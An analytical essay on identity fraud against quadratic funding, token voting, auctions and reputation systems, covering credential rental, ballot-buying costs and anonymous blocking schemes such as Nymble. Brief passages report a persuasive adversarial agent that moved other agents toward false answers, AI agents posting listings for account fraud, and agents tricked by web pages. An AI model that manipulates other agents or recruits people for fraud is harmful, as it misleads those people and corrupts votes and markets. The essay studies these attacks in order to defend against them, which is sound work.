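*α*(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)² + (1 − *α*)(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the contributions and *α* lies between 0 and 1. They take *α* = 0.1 and a fraudster who poses as 20 people and gives *x* dollars as each. By their calculation she spends 20*x* and her project receives 40*x*, and fraud pays only for someone with more than 1/*α* = 10 identities. But this leaves out the second half of their own formula, which adds another 18*x*. With it, her profit is *α*(*k* − 1)*B*, which is positive from the second identity on. At *α* = 0.1 and *B* = $100, four identities earn her $30 and 25 earn her $240. A weaker match makes the fraud less lucrative, but it doesn't create a safe number of extra identities.

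The proof that quadratic funding is optimal assumes that the sponsor can tell citizens apart. Buterin and colleagues write that without control over fraud, the mechanism becomes "a money pump for the first fraudster to come along".

### Quadratic voting without a cap

Blockchain communities are particularly interested in quadratic voting. Many of them govern themselves as decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members usually get one vote per token, so the largest holders decide. Counting the square root of each wallet's balance instead could reduce those holders' influence, but anyone can gain votes by splitting their tokens among more wallets. Defenders of the idea have replied that transaction fees make splitting unattractive.

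Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) tested that reply in *Concave is the New Linear*. If each extra wallet costs *c* tokens in fees, an attacker with *A* tokens who puts *w* tokens in each wallet can afford *A*/(*w* + *c*) wallets, which gives her *A*√*w*/(*w* + *c*) votes. She gets the most votes, *A*/(2√*c*), when *w* = *c*. If a wallet costs one token, someone with 10,000 tokens should open 5,000 wallets with one token in each. She gets 5,000 votes instead of the 100 she would have with a single wallet, and doubling her tokens doubles her votes. Higher fees lower the number of votes per token, but votes still grow in proportion to tokens. Bennett and colleagues prove that the same happens under any rule that gives larger balances diminishing returns.

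They then recalculated 50 past proposals from five DAOs. For Uniswap, a large token exchange, matching the voting power of everyone who took part would have cost an average of $302.6 million under one vote per token. Under quadratic voting, it would have cost about $75,000 if the tokens were split across many wallets. The same $75,000 in one wallet would have brought only 1/259 of the votes needed. These figures assume that honest voters don't split their own tokens and that no extra voters turn out to resist. The second assumption is doubtful when real money is at stake, but only an enormous turnout would close a gap of 4,000 to one.

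With a cap of *k* wallets per person, votes again grow with the square root of tokens. The holder of 10,000 tokens gets at most √(10,000*k*) votes, or 200 with *k* = 4, and doubling her tokens raises that to only 283. So even a cap well above one is useful here, unlike in the consultation.

For communities that can't identify people, Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring a proposal to pass two separate votes, one quadratic and one with a vote per token. An attacker who splits tokens among many accounts can win the first vote cheaply but still has to pay full price to win the second. This protects a treasury against a cheap takeover, but it doesn't reduce the power of members who are already rich, as quadratic voting was meant to do. They also suggest requiring yes votes from a quorum of verified people, which again needs someone to verify them.

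### Rules under which extra names bring no gain

Some mechanisms don't need a cap on identities, because a principal with a hundred does no better than with one. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; journal version 2004) calls an auction mechanism false-name-proof if bidding truthfully under a single name is every bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do.

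They show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction fails this test. In a VCG auction, the goods go to whoever values them most, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part. If nobody uses false names, no bidder can gain by misstating what the goods are worth to her.

Suppose, using their numbers, that a city auctions two neighbouring market stalls for a day. Ana values each stall at $7 and the pair at $14. Ben values the pair at $12 but has no use for just one.

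- If Ana bids under one name, she wins both stalls. Ben would have got $12 of value without her and gets nothing with her, so she pays $12.
- If she bids under two names, each asking for a different stall at $7, each name wins one. Take away either name and Ben wins the pair, worth $12, whereas with that name present the others get only $7 of value. Each name therefore pays $5, and Ana pays $10.

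The second name saves her $2 at the city's expense, and it doesn't take 500 agents.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no payment rule can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to those who value them most. To see why, suppose two separate people each want one of the same stalls at $7, against Ben's $12. An efficient auction gives them the stalls, but it can't charge either of them much more than $5. Someone who valued a stall at $5.01 would also have won it and wouldn't have agreed to pay more than that, so a $7 bidder who was charged more could have claimed to be that person. Next, suppose Ana wants both stalls at $7 each. The auction can't charge her much more than $10, or she would pretend to be those two people. Finally, suppose the stalls are worth only $5.50 each to her, or $11 in all. Ben should now win, but if Ana claims $7 each, she wins both for about $10 and gains nearly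 a dollar. So in any efficient auction, Ana can gain either by using a second name or by lying about her values.

The city therefore has to give something up. It could always sell the stalls as a pair to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Bidding under extra names could then only raise the price Ana pays. But if two different people each want one stall at $7, the pair goes to Ben, who values it at $12, even though selling the stalls separately would produce $14 of value. The earlier paper *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a protocol called LDS that also resists false names. LDS did better than bundling in the paper's simulations, but it doesn't guarantee the best allocation.

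The VCG auction is already false-name-proof, with no trade-off needed, if it sells many identical items and each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The problem in the stalls example arose because Ben valued the two stalls more as a pair than separately.

A more recent example comes from derivatives exchanges, where traders often hold anonymous accounts. When one trader's losses exceed her collateral, the exchange may forcibly buy back part of other traders' positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) proves that traders can't reduce this buyback by splitting an account if the exchange targets the accounts with the highest leverage, the ratio of position to collateral. For example, a trader with a position of 100 and collateral of 20 has a leverage of 5. She might put 60 of the position and 10 of the collateral in one account and the rest in another, giving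 leverages of 6 and 4. However she splits it, at least one account will have a leverage of 5 or more, so splitting never helps her and may make things worse.

Both of these rules apply to money and goods, which don't multiply when Ana opens another account, but votes do. A rule that gave 500 matching ballots from Ana no more effect than one would treat 500 matching ballots from 500 residents the same way, because the city receives the same ballots in both cases. To respond to how many people want something, the city therefore needs some way to tell how many people there are.

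### Endorsements from one principal

Reputation systems also count people, usually implicitly. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent checks an unfamiliar counterparty's record in a shared reputation pool before making a deal. The counterparty has registered many identities, which have vouched for one another and built up clean histories. The record therefore seems to show a popular business with many independent customers, and the praise hides the few real warnings, so the agent goes ahead with the deal.

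They propose tying each identity to a verified principal, so that the pool can recognise and disregard endorsements that all lead back to one principal. How many it should disregard depends on whether the principal is endorsing itself. If Ana's 500 agents endorse Ben's repair service, the pool should count her once, because she may be a real customer, but it should count none of them if they endorse her own repair service.

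Reid and colleagues would let other agents and services see when several agents share a principal, which reveals more than is needed to count each principal once. Ana's agents could instead attach a nullifier whose context is the counterparty they are endorsing. The pool would then keep only one of their 500 endorsements of Ben's service, and nobody could tell that the same person had also endorsed a translator. The same check would keep only one review if her agents posted 500 bad reviews of a rival.

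Preventing self-endorsement takes one more step. When Ana registers her repair service, the pool can require her to publish her own nullifier for that service, with a proof that it comes from her credential. If another of her agents later endorses the service, it will produce the same nullifier, and the pool will drop the endorsement. The context must also last as long as the record. If it restarted every month, Ana could endorse Ben twelve times a year.

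So a nullifier per counterparty is enough to count each endorser once. It isn't enough for everything a reputation pool might want to do:

- Ana could abandon a service with bad reviews and register a new one. To prevent this, the pool needs one record per principal, which links all the services she sells.
- The pool might want to give more weight to endorsers who have been reliable in the past. It would have to connect a person's endorsements to each other, or her credential would have to carry a hidden score.
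- Twenty separate people might agree to endorse one another. That pattern shows up only when someone can see who endorsed whom across many records.

Endorsements can be inaccurate even when they are counted correctly. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to overweight praise and underweight criticism when summarising agents' reports about each other. A good pool of reports would need to resist false identities and reward people for reporting bad experiences, and Reid and colleagues know of no deployed system that does both.

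### Charging for identities instead of capping them

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum and helped design quadratic funding, has argued against lowering *k* to one, even though a lower *k* has always looked better so far. He thinks a strict limit of one identity per person harms pseudonymity, and that it would be better if *N* identities cost about *N*².

On a forum with *k* = 1, Ana's questions about an illness, her complaints about her employer and her opinions on the street closure all appear under one pseudonym. The cryptography hides her name, but readers can work out who she is from what she writes. If her employer makes her open the app and show her account, it sees all of these posts. With three identities, she could post about each topic under a separate pseudonym.

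Under the *N*² rule, with a unit price of $1, one identity costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The *N*th identity by itself costs 2*N* − 1 dollars. Ana could easily afford three, but 500 would cost her $250,000, compared with $500 at a flat price. Someone with 100 times as much to spend gets only ten times as many identities, just as 100 times as many credits buy only ten times as many votes in quadratic voting.

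Whether the rising price works better than a hard cap depends on what the identities are for. On a forum, the rising price seems better to me than a limit of one for most purposes, since a few spare pseudonyms do little damage.

In a vote, even a second identity breaks the rule that residents count equally, and charging for extra identities would let richer residents break it more often. In quadratic funding, the rising price barely protects the sponsor. If Ana puts $100 into her own project, a second identity costs her $3 more and brings in another $100. Her best plan is to buy 50 identities for $2,500, which raises the project's total to $5,000 and leaves her $2,400 ahead after subtracting her own $100, whereas a cap of one identity would leave her with nothing to gain.

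The price rule also requires enrolment, because charging Ana $3 for her second identity requires somebody to know that it is her second. Bennett and colleagues point out that a fee that rises with the number of wallets a person holds requires linking those wallets to the person, which is also a problem for a cap. An issuer that can't recognise Ana would sell her 500 identities at the first-identity price of $1 each.

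If an issuer enrols each person only once, a forum could use numbered slots to charge people more for each extra account without learning who they are. It could charge 2*j* − 1 dollars to open an account with slot *j*, and have Ana's proof reveal the slot number but not her secret. She can use the $1 slot only once, so her next account has to use the $3 slot. The forum would learn that the owner of the second account probably has a first one, but not which it is, provided that her payments don't reveal it. This pricing would still fail if she could cheaply rent other people's first slots.

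### Influence that needs only one identity

A principal with one identity can still have far more influence than her neighbours, most plainly through money. With *k* = 1, quadratic voting gives someone with 100 times the tokens ten times the votes, and an auction sells to the highest bidder. In the consultation, Ana can't buy extra ballots from the city, but she can pay for advertisements.

Even if everyone may send only one agent to negotiate, the person with the most capable agent still tends to get the best deal. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents did significantly better in negotiations with other agents. Reid and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, not yet observed at scale, in which successful agents earn money that buys more computing power, which makes them more successful still.

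A single agent can also win by persuading others. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding one persuasive adversarial agent to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. If those agents had then voted, every ballot would have come from a separate, legitimate participant. If residents let their agents discuss the street closure and recommend a choice, Ana might do better with one convincing agent than with 500 ballots. The experiment used agents in a set debate, though, and residents who read the arguments themselves may be harder to persuade.

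### Agreements among separate people

By trading votes, people with one identity each can get much of the effect Ana would get from having several. Suppose she and Ben each have 100 credits under quadratic voting. Ana cares only about a library, and Ben only about a playground. If each votes alone, each project gets 10 votes. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 votes.

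*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme in which Optimism, a blockchain network, pays projects for work they have already done. Voters can't split their votes among wallets, but the paper shows that two who collude can each raise their voting power by a factor of √2, as much as if each had a second identity. Similarly, a group of *m* people with *m* favourite projects can get √(*mB*) votes for each project, as if every member had *m* identities.

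The equivalent trick in quadratic funding earns money. If Ana and Ben each have a project and $100, and each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, so both double their money. Ben can do even better by cheating. If he puts his whole $100 into his own project while Ana still splits hers, his project receives about $291 and hers receives $50. In a single round, Ana therefore has good reason not to trust him. But *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that such mutual backing can be part of a stable equilibrium when rounds keep recurring, since Ben would lose her support in the next round. Larger groups can profit even if some members don't pay their share.

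Buterin and colleagues are more hopeful about large groups. They imagine 100 people who each put in $1,000 at *α* = 0.1 and divide the resulting $1,000,000 equally, so each makes $9,000. A member who secretly pays nothing loses only $199 of her share and saves $1,000, which leaves her $801 better off. (The part of the formula they leave out changes these figures only slightly.) The group should therefore fall apart unless it can watch its members and punish those who don't pay.

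Ana's 100 identities would never cheat her in this way, but real partners might, and they would also want a share. A cap forces her to find such partners, so it gives some protection even where collusion is possible. The protection is weaker when partners can easily check on each other. Public contributions make checking easy, and agents could make it easier by releasing one person's payment only when the others have paid.

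### Discounting people who are connected

A mechanism could be designed to give less weight to people who are likely to act together. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) introduced versions of quadratic funding that do this in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) studied a crowdfunding platform that had used ordinary quadratic funding. They trace its problems to a model of people as isolated and selfish, and present a replacement called Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding.

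A simplified version adds up the contributions within each group of connected people before taking the square root. If three strangers give $100 each, the project gets (10 + 10 + 10)² = $900. If the three are colleagues, it gets (√300)² = $300, the amount they gave. If Ana's 25 identities were all in one group, her $100 would again be worth $100.

The same idea works for votes. In an example from *Plural Voting Model*, three of five voters know each other and the other two know nobody. The method reduces the trio's influence, and the option with support from separate groups wins by 4.56 to 3.464.

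All of this depends on knowing who is connected to whom. The Plurality Network, a volunteer group, first identified connections using people's workplaces and, playfully, their political ideology in the computer game *Civilization VI*. It suggests communities could add geography, shared investors or verified credentials. If people report these facts themselves, Ana can give her identities 25 different employers. Signed credentials from employers would be harder to fake, but each fact attached to a contribution narrows down who made it.

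The sponsor could instead infer connections between people from whether they keep backing the same projects. To do this, it would need to see every project each person supported in a round. A separate nullifier for each project would hide that, so the nullifier's context would have to be the whole round. Ana's contributions within the round would then be linkable to each other, but not to her contributions in the next round.

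Even with good information, the discount would affect people who share a need as well as people who conspire. Parents at one school may all want the same crossing because their children use the same road, and the rule would treat them much like a cartel. It would also reward them for hiding that they know each other. Buterin and colleagues noticed a related paradox in the original design, which is meant to strengthen communities but works best when contributors have no strong ties.

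## Rented, sold and coerced credentials

Even if each resident gets only one ballot, Ana can pay other residents for theirs. Suppose Carla, who wasn't planning to vote, accepts $13 to let one of Ana's agents use her credential. Carla's phone certifies the agent's key for the consultation, as it would for her own agent. The agent then files a ballot with a nullifier computed from Carla's secret.

The city confirms that the issuer has enrolled this secret, that the ballot is within the quota and that the nullifier is new. None of these checks depends on who chose the vote, so the city receives the same proof whether the agent works for Carla or Ana. Even a delegation token naming Carla wouldn't help, because she did authorize the agent. Porcelli accepts the same limitation in the Clear Human Web, where the quota limits only how much each person can rent out.

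Ana could get the use of Carla's credential in several ways:

- In a sale, Carla hands over her secret for good.
- In a rental, she lets Ana use some of her quota, once or regularly, and keeps the credential.
- Under coercion, an employer or relative forces her to do either.
- In a theft, somebody uses the credential without her knowledge.

A victim will usually report the theft of her credential once she notices it. Someone who is coerced may be too afraid to report it, and Carla has no reason to report a rental that earns her money. Carla will also turn up for any new identity check if Ana pays her to, while a thief can't get the victim to turn up.

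### Paid participants in Idena

The best evidence of rental comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to take a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, in each of which they chose the arrangement of pictures that told a story. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts up to May 2022. It estimates from anecdotes that an unusually quick person could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three.

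Idena also made accounts risky to buy. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and cash in the stake. This seems to have discouraged sales, but operators began hiring people instead. Some gave participants modified software that hid the account's key, so the participant solved the puzzles while the operator controlled the account. By December 2020, one Russian operator had found over 500 people who would solve the puzzles, or recruit others to solve them, for payment in local currency.

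From March 2021, Idena let accounts join openly declared pools. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same time or one right after another, and for rewards that flowed to the operator. With minor exceptions, every pool showed both patterns, which suggest that the operator had the accounts' keys. They counted pools that had sent each other money as one entity, which left 23 entities. By May 2022, these controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

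The evidence that operators had the keys is strong, but what the participants understood is less clear. Operators paid them outside the blockchain, so the transactions don't show who got how much. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most participants were "puppets", partly because they found no advertisements for key-keeping services and no complaints from customers. Some participants may have understood the bargain and liked it, since a pool saved them from running a computer continuously. The 40% may also be too low, because the study didn't examine 84 smaller pools, which held another 21.5% of the accounts. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its tokens.

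Operators could rent people cheaply. The median reward was $14 per account per round, for work that the paper variously puts at 15 or 30 minutes. It roughly estimates median wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators recruited. An operator who paid those wages could keep about $13 of the $14.

The study's closest evidence of coercion is an Egyptian operator's video of children taking part. It's unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

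The pools had little say over Idena's rules, because each pool got only one vote. Pools with more than 15 accounts had about 61% of the accounts and 2.4% of the votes. But this limit worked only because operators chose to declare their pools, which saved them from running a separate computer for each account. They could have dissolved the pools and recovered the votes three rounds later. In the street consultation, where only votes are at stake, Ana would have no reason to declare that she was renting ballots.

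In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), Bryan Ford warned that an attacker could hire people through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to pass tests like Idena's.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

Agents can take over much of the tedious work of finding and paying hundreds of people. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can post tasks for people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February, and two coders classified each one independently. Ninety-nine had been posted through software interfaces rather than the website. People can use those interfaces too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the listings, but one account posted 20 of them with a median of 28 seconds between posts.

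Some listings asked for something close to a rented identity. Eight involved account fraud, at a median price of $13 per worker. They included requests for Gmail and Google Voice accounts from up to 100 people, and an offer of $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Five others offered a median of $4 for registering on cryptocurrency or financial platforms through a referral link and completing the identity check.

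These are advertised prices, and few of the deals seem to have gone through. By one of the paper's counts, posters had filled only 0.8% of the places they offered. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. The $25 per worker in the paper's abstract is the median for all listings, including legitimate ones. The number of abusive listings is uncertain, since the paper gives 35 across its six categories but 51 in its test of screening rules. The study didn't measure trade in personhood credentials, so its prices are only a rough guide to what a ballot might cost.

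A buyer also has to check that workers did what she paid for. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the proof requested in 981 listings, nearly all on RentAHuman. Such proof can require workers to reveal their identity or location, or to use a personal account. Ana could skip this check if her own agent filed the ballots.

### Trade in World ID accounts

There are also older reports of people selling actual personhood credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk article about sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites who offered verifications for World's app, with credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID cost $30 at one point. These reports don't establish how many accounts were sold.

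World planned to let people return to an Orb and have their World ID reissued, which would cancel the old one. A buyer would then risk the seller cancelling the ID the next day. As of December 2023, Ohlhaver and colleagues believed reissuing wasn't available yet, but World had made it a priority for 2024. World had also proposed having the user's phone check her face.

Reissue would hinder someone who wanted to use a bought account for months, but it might not help the city. If the city refused to replace lost credentials until voting closed, Ana could be sure that any credential she bought would stay valid until she used it.

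### What 500 ballots would cost

Suppose Ana needs *M* extra ballots, and each person she rents from supplies *k* ballots and charges *r* dollars. She needs *M*/*k* people, rounded up, and pays *r* times that number. For 500 ballots, she needs 500 people if *k* = 1 and 100 if *k* = 5.

| Price per person | Where the price comes from | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | About half an hour at the estimated Russian wage | $500 | $100 |
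| $4 | RentAHuman referral listings | $2,000 | $400 |
| $13 | RentAHuman account-fraud listings | $6,500 | $1,300 |
| $30 | Alleged price of a World ID | $15,000 | $3,000 |

These prices are only illustrative. Ana can't hire abroad if the issuer enrols only residents, and residents of a rich city would probably want more than $1.

The calculation also assumes that recruiting costs nothing and that everyone charges the same flat fee, hands over their whole quota and does what they promised. If people charged by the ballot instead, 500 ballots would cost the same under either quota, though with *k* = 5 Ana would still have fewer people to recruit. The saving depends on other voters using only one ballot each. If they all used five, Ana would need about five times as many ballots for the same effect.

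Suppose winning is worth $50,000 to a developer, and 500 extra ballots would raise the chance of winning from 10% to 90%. The ballots are then worth $40,000. With *k* = 1, the attack is profitable if each person charges less than $80, and with *k* = 5, less than $400. Every price in the table is well below $80.

Ana may need fewer than 500 ballots. If the other 1,999 voters split 60 to 40 against her, she could win with her own ballot and 399 rented from residents who weren't going to vote. Or she could rent 200 from residents who would have voted against her, since each of those also takes a vote away from the other side, though they would presumably charge more.

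Other mechanisms give quite different results. Renting a credential to claim a shop's $10 discount a second time loses money if the rent is $13, but is worthwhile at $4. Quadratic funding is much more vulnerable to rented credentials. If Ana splits $100 of her own among her identities, each one she rents for $13 brings her another $100 of the sponsor's money, a net gain of $87, until that money runs out.

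A low quota also makes the scheme harder to hide, because Ana has to rent from more people. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 37% with 100 people and 0.7% with 500. An agent could make reports less likely by describing the task vaguely, since RentAHuman workers see a task's description but not its purpose.

A cap on each principal's influence is useful even when people can rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues present personhood credentials as a way to reduce the impact of sockpuppets, fake accounts that pose as separate people. Renting credentials from 500 people costs more than opening 500 accounts with a script, and the extra cost may deter most people from using sockpuppets on a forum.

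### Making a credential risky to share

To deter the developer at *k* = 1, the city would have to raise the price above $80. One way is to make Carla risk something valuable when she shares her credential. *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and colleagues, 2024) proposes tokens that nobody can use without knowing a valuable secret of the owner's, such as the key to a wallet with money in it.

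If Carla's wallet holds $500 and she thinks there's a 10% chance that Ana would empty it, she should want about $50 more, which raises her price from $13 to $63. The developer would still profit at that price. Residents with less in their wallets would charge less.

Carla could also avoid the risk by keeping the secret to herself and helping Ana use the token. When the city asks for a proof, Ana's agent passes the request to Carla's phone and sends the phone's answer back to the city. Kretzler and Li (2025) point out in *No Honor Among Crooks* that the earlier design doesn't account for this kind of help.

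Kretzler and Li propose betrayable tokens to fix this. Anyone who can use a bought token either already knows the seller's secret or can steal it unnoticed while the seller is helping. Carla then risks her $500 even if she never hands over the secret. Kretzler and Li prove that their protocol has this property and have implemented it. However, Porcelli notes that no standard includes these tokens, and that using them in the Clear Human Web would require new cryptography in wallets.

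Carla is deterred only if she expects the renter to betray her. A renter who returns to the same people every month would lose her suppliers if she robbed them, and relatives may trust each other. Idena's stake instead gave participants a reason to betray operators. One operator complained of a stolen balance, and the transactions suggested that a participant had taken the keys and the money. But such thefts were rare, and participants who never had their keys couldn't commit them.

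Revealing a holder's secret when they exceed their quota doesn't help either, because Ana can stay within each person's quota. Ana can also always pay Carla to vote as Ana asks using Carla's own token, so that Carla doesn't hand anything over.

### Hardware, proof of control and fresh checks

A phone can keep a credential's key in a secure chip that uses the key without revealing it. Carla then can't sell a copy of the key, and a thief can't copy it from her files. But she can still sell the phone, or approve any request Ana's agents send to it.

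Secure hardware can even make vote-selling easier. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how a voter could put her key in sealed hardware that auctions her vote and proves to the buyer how it was cast. The buyer doesn't have to trust the voter, who may not know how her vote was cast.

Proofs of complete knowledge are meant to stop a holder from using sealed hardware to sell control over her key. The holder proves that she can use the key for any purpose, which she couldn't do if the hardware restricted it. For example, Alice might lock her key so that it can sign only a ballot for Bob, and sell that guarantee to Mallory. If Alice first has to prove that she can sign any ballot, she can't give Mallory that guarantee. But the proof shows only that someone has full use of the key, who may not be the person the issuer enrolled. Idena's operators had full use of their participants' keys, so they could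 presumably have produced the proof.

A face or iris check at the time of voting would stop most thieves and force a buyer to bring the seller back for each vote. World's white paper says its proposed face check can't guarantee that a user's phone is running the right software or that the camera image is real. Even a perfect check would show only that the seller was present. Operators on Idena paid people to be present every few weeks, so a new check might raise the price by little more than the value of a few minutes of the seller's time.

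Short epochs limit how long a stolen or sold credential works. If credentials expire weekly, a buyer has to go back to the seller every week, which would be a nuisance for someone running hundreds of forum accounts. But Ana needs each credential only once, for the consultation. Idena's short epochs didn't stop the pools and gave their operators a regular task to pay people for.

Coercion may need a different remedy, because the victim, unlike a seller, wants to escape the arrangement. The city could let a later ballot replace an earlier one with the same nullifier. Carla could then vote as her employer demanded and change her vote at home. This would also make buyers less able to rely on a vote she sold them. But if her employer had her secret, he could replace her vote just before the deadline.

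Some voting systems are receipt-free, which means voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. This would protect Carla if she cast the ballot herself, but Ana doesn't need a receipt if her own agent casts it.

### Stopping buyers without stopping one's own agents

Carla can most safely delegate her ballot, or rent it out, by having her phone certify an agent's key for only one slot in one consultation. The agent then can't use the rest of her quota. This limit protects her from mistakes by her own agent, and equally from Ana if Ana rents the slot. Better delegation tools may lower the price of renting, because people who rent out their quota would risk less.

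Measures that require Carla to be present also restrict her own agent. If every use requires scanning her face, the agent can't work while she sleeps. With short epochs, it has to stop each time her credential expires and wait for her to renew it. If the key can't leave her phone, a ban on certificates would make both Ana's agent and Carla's own depend on that phone for every use.

If Carla's agent has to give a proof of complete knowledge, it needs unrestricted use of her key, which would be dangerous if a web page tricked the agent. Her phone could give the proof instead, but then the agent can't work without the phone.

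A valuable secret is more selective, because it discourages Carla only from sharing with someone she doesn't trust. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, the secret stays with her. But if a company hosts the agent, the company could steal the secret, much as a buyer could if she sold her credential. With betrayable tokens, even keeping the secret on her phone might not protect her, because the company could steal it while the phone was helping the agent. People who use hosted assistants would therefore have to trust the host not to steal their secrets.

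The right balance depends on what the credential is for. A search service could accept certificates and tolerate some renting, because each free search is worth little. For a ballot, the city could require Carla to approve the final choice on her phone. This takes only a moment and would catch many thefts and misled agents, but it wouldn't stop her from approving the choice Ana paid for.

A polling booth makes paid votes unreliable because the buyer cannot watch the seller vote. Carla can take Ana's money, vote the other way and claim that she kept her promise. The city could get the same protection by requiring residents to vote in person, but then they could not use their agents to vote.

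## Sanctions against a principal whose name is unknown

Suppose a bakery takes orders from agents and lets their principals stay anonymous. Ana's agent orders 50 custom cakes that cost the bakery $100 each to make, and nobody collects them, so the bakery loses $5,000. It holds a $200 deposit from Ana and knows her pseudonym, but not her name.

Holding her accountable could mean any of three things:

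- making her stop, so that none of her agents can order again
- making her pay for the cakes
- identifying her to a court or to the bakery

An anonymous credential lets a business block a principal without knowing her name, because the business only has to recognise her when she comes back. The business can also make her pay, up to the amount she set aside beforehand. It can't identify her unless somebody has kept a way to recover her name.

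Punishing the agent alone achieves little because, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, its controller can replace it fairly cheaply. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its liabilities and reopens under a new name. In the system *AgentCity* (2026) proposes, sanctions instead fall on the human principal, who can lose money and reputation or have her agent frozen.

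### Why simple tokens leave nobody able to act

If Ana presents a blind-signed token at each visit, the bakery sees the misuse but can't tell who is responsible, or even whether two orders came from the same person. The issuer knows that Ana collected tokens but can't see where she used them. The bakery could send the issuer a used token as evidence, but the issuer couldn't link it to Ana because it signed the token without seeing it.

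Porcelli acknowledges this gap in the token version of the Clear Human Web. A site can shorten its sessions or slow requests, but it can't refuse one visitor for the rest of the epoch. The issuer can refuse someone a refill, but only based on her refill pattern. If Ana collects 20 tokens every epoch like everyone else, the issuer sees nothing wrong.

To sanction a principal whose name is unknown, each use of the credential has to carry either a value that the site will recognise next time or an encrypted message that a third party can open.

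### Blocking a pseudonym

A nullifier is the simplest value to recognise, but not every nullifier is suitable. On the forum that allows three comments a day, each of Ana's comments has a different nullifier. Blocking the nullifier on an abusive comment achieves nothing, because she has already used it and the forum can't tell which other two nullifiers are hers. The forum would need a nullifier without a slot number, which would give Ana one pseudonym for the whole day. It could then block that pseudonym, but it could also link all her comments from that day.

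The forum decides whom to block without having to prove anything, and it learns nothing new about Ana. If it blocks her by mistake, she can prove that the pseudonym is hers and ask the forum to unblock it, without giving her name. Otherwise the block ends with the epoch, when her pseudonym changes. A longer epoch makes the punishment more serious but lets the forum link more of what she writes.

### Nymble

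Nymble, a system for blocking anonymous users, links a user's visits only after a complaint. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (*Nymble*, 2011) designed it for sites such as Wikipedia, where vandals had hidden behind Tor and administrators had responded by blocking all Tor users, including well-behaved ones.

Two separate managers run the system. With the paper's suggested settings, it works like this:

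1. Ana connects directly to the Pseudonym Manager, which sees her IP address and gives her a pseudonym for the day. It doesn't learn which sites she plans to visit.
2. She shows the pseudonym to the Nymble Manager through Tor and asks for tickets to one site. She gets 288, one for every five minutes of the day. This manager knows the site but not her address.
3. On each visit she presents the current ticket. The site can't link her tickets to one another, but each contains encrypted data that the Nymble Manager can read.
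4. If she vandalises a page, the site sends that ticket to the Nymble Manager, which returns a number called a seed.
5. The site uses the seed to calculate what her tickets will look like for the rest of the day, and refuses them.

Each period's seed is a hash of the one before, and each ticket's identifier is a hash of that period's seed. The site can therefore keep hashing to find later tickets, but it can't reverse a hash to find earlier ones. If Ana vandalises a page at 10:00 and the site complains at 14:00, it can recognise her from 14:00 until midnight, but her visits before 14:00 stay unlinkable. Her software also checks a signed list before each visit and disconnects if she is on it, so the site doesn't learn when she tried to return.

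Because a complaint reveals so little, sites can block people for any reason. Tsang and colleagues consider this essential for offences that are hard to define mathematically, such as a dubious edit. Schemes that expose a secret after overuse need no human judgement, but they work only for offences that can be defined mathematically.

In Nymble, every block expires at the end of the day, for innocent and guilty users alike. An honest Nymble Manager never removes anyone from a list before then, so a user blocked by mistake has no quick appeal. A site must complain on the same day as the offence, so a bakery that discovers the next morning that nobody collected its cakes would be too late. A month-long window would catch more offenders, but it would also make mistaken blocks last longer. The implementation identifies people by IP address, so someone who is later assigned a blocked user's address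 could be blocked by mistake.

Users must trust Nymble's two managers not to collude, since together they could work out who visited which site. BLAC and PEREA can block users without a trusted party. They protect privacy better, but Nymble checks visitors several orders of magnitude faster.

### Refusing to renew a credential

A moderator that uses Anonymous Credit Tokens can block someone by withholding her next credential, without keeping a blocklist. The moderator decides this alone, without needing proof or learning who she is.

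However, it has to decide before it returns a new credential, because afterwards it can't tell which of the credentials in circulation is Ana's. This works against an agent that sends a burst of suspicious requests, but not against Ana's orders, which look normal until nobody collects the cakes.

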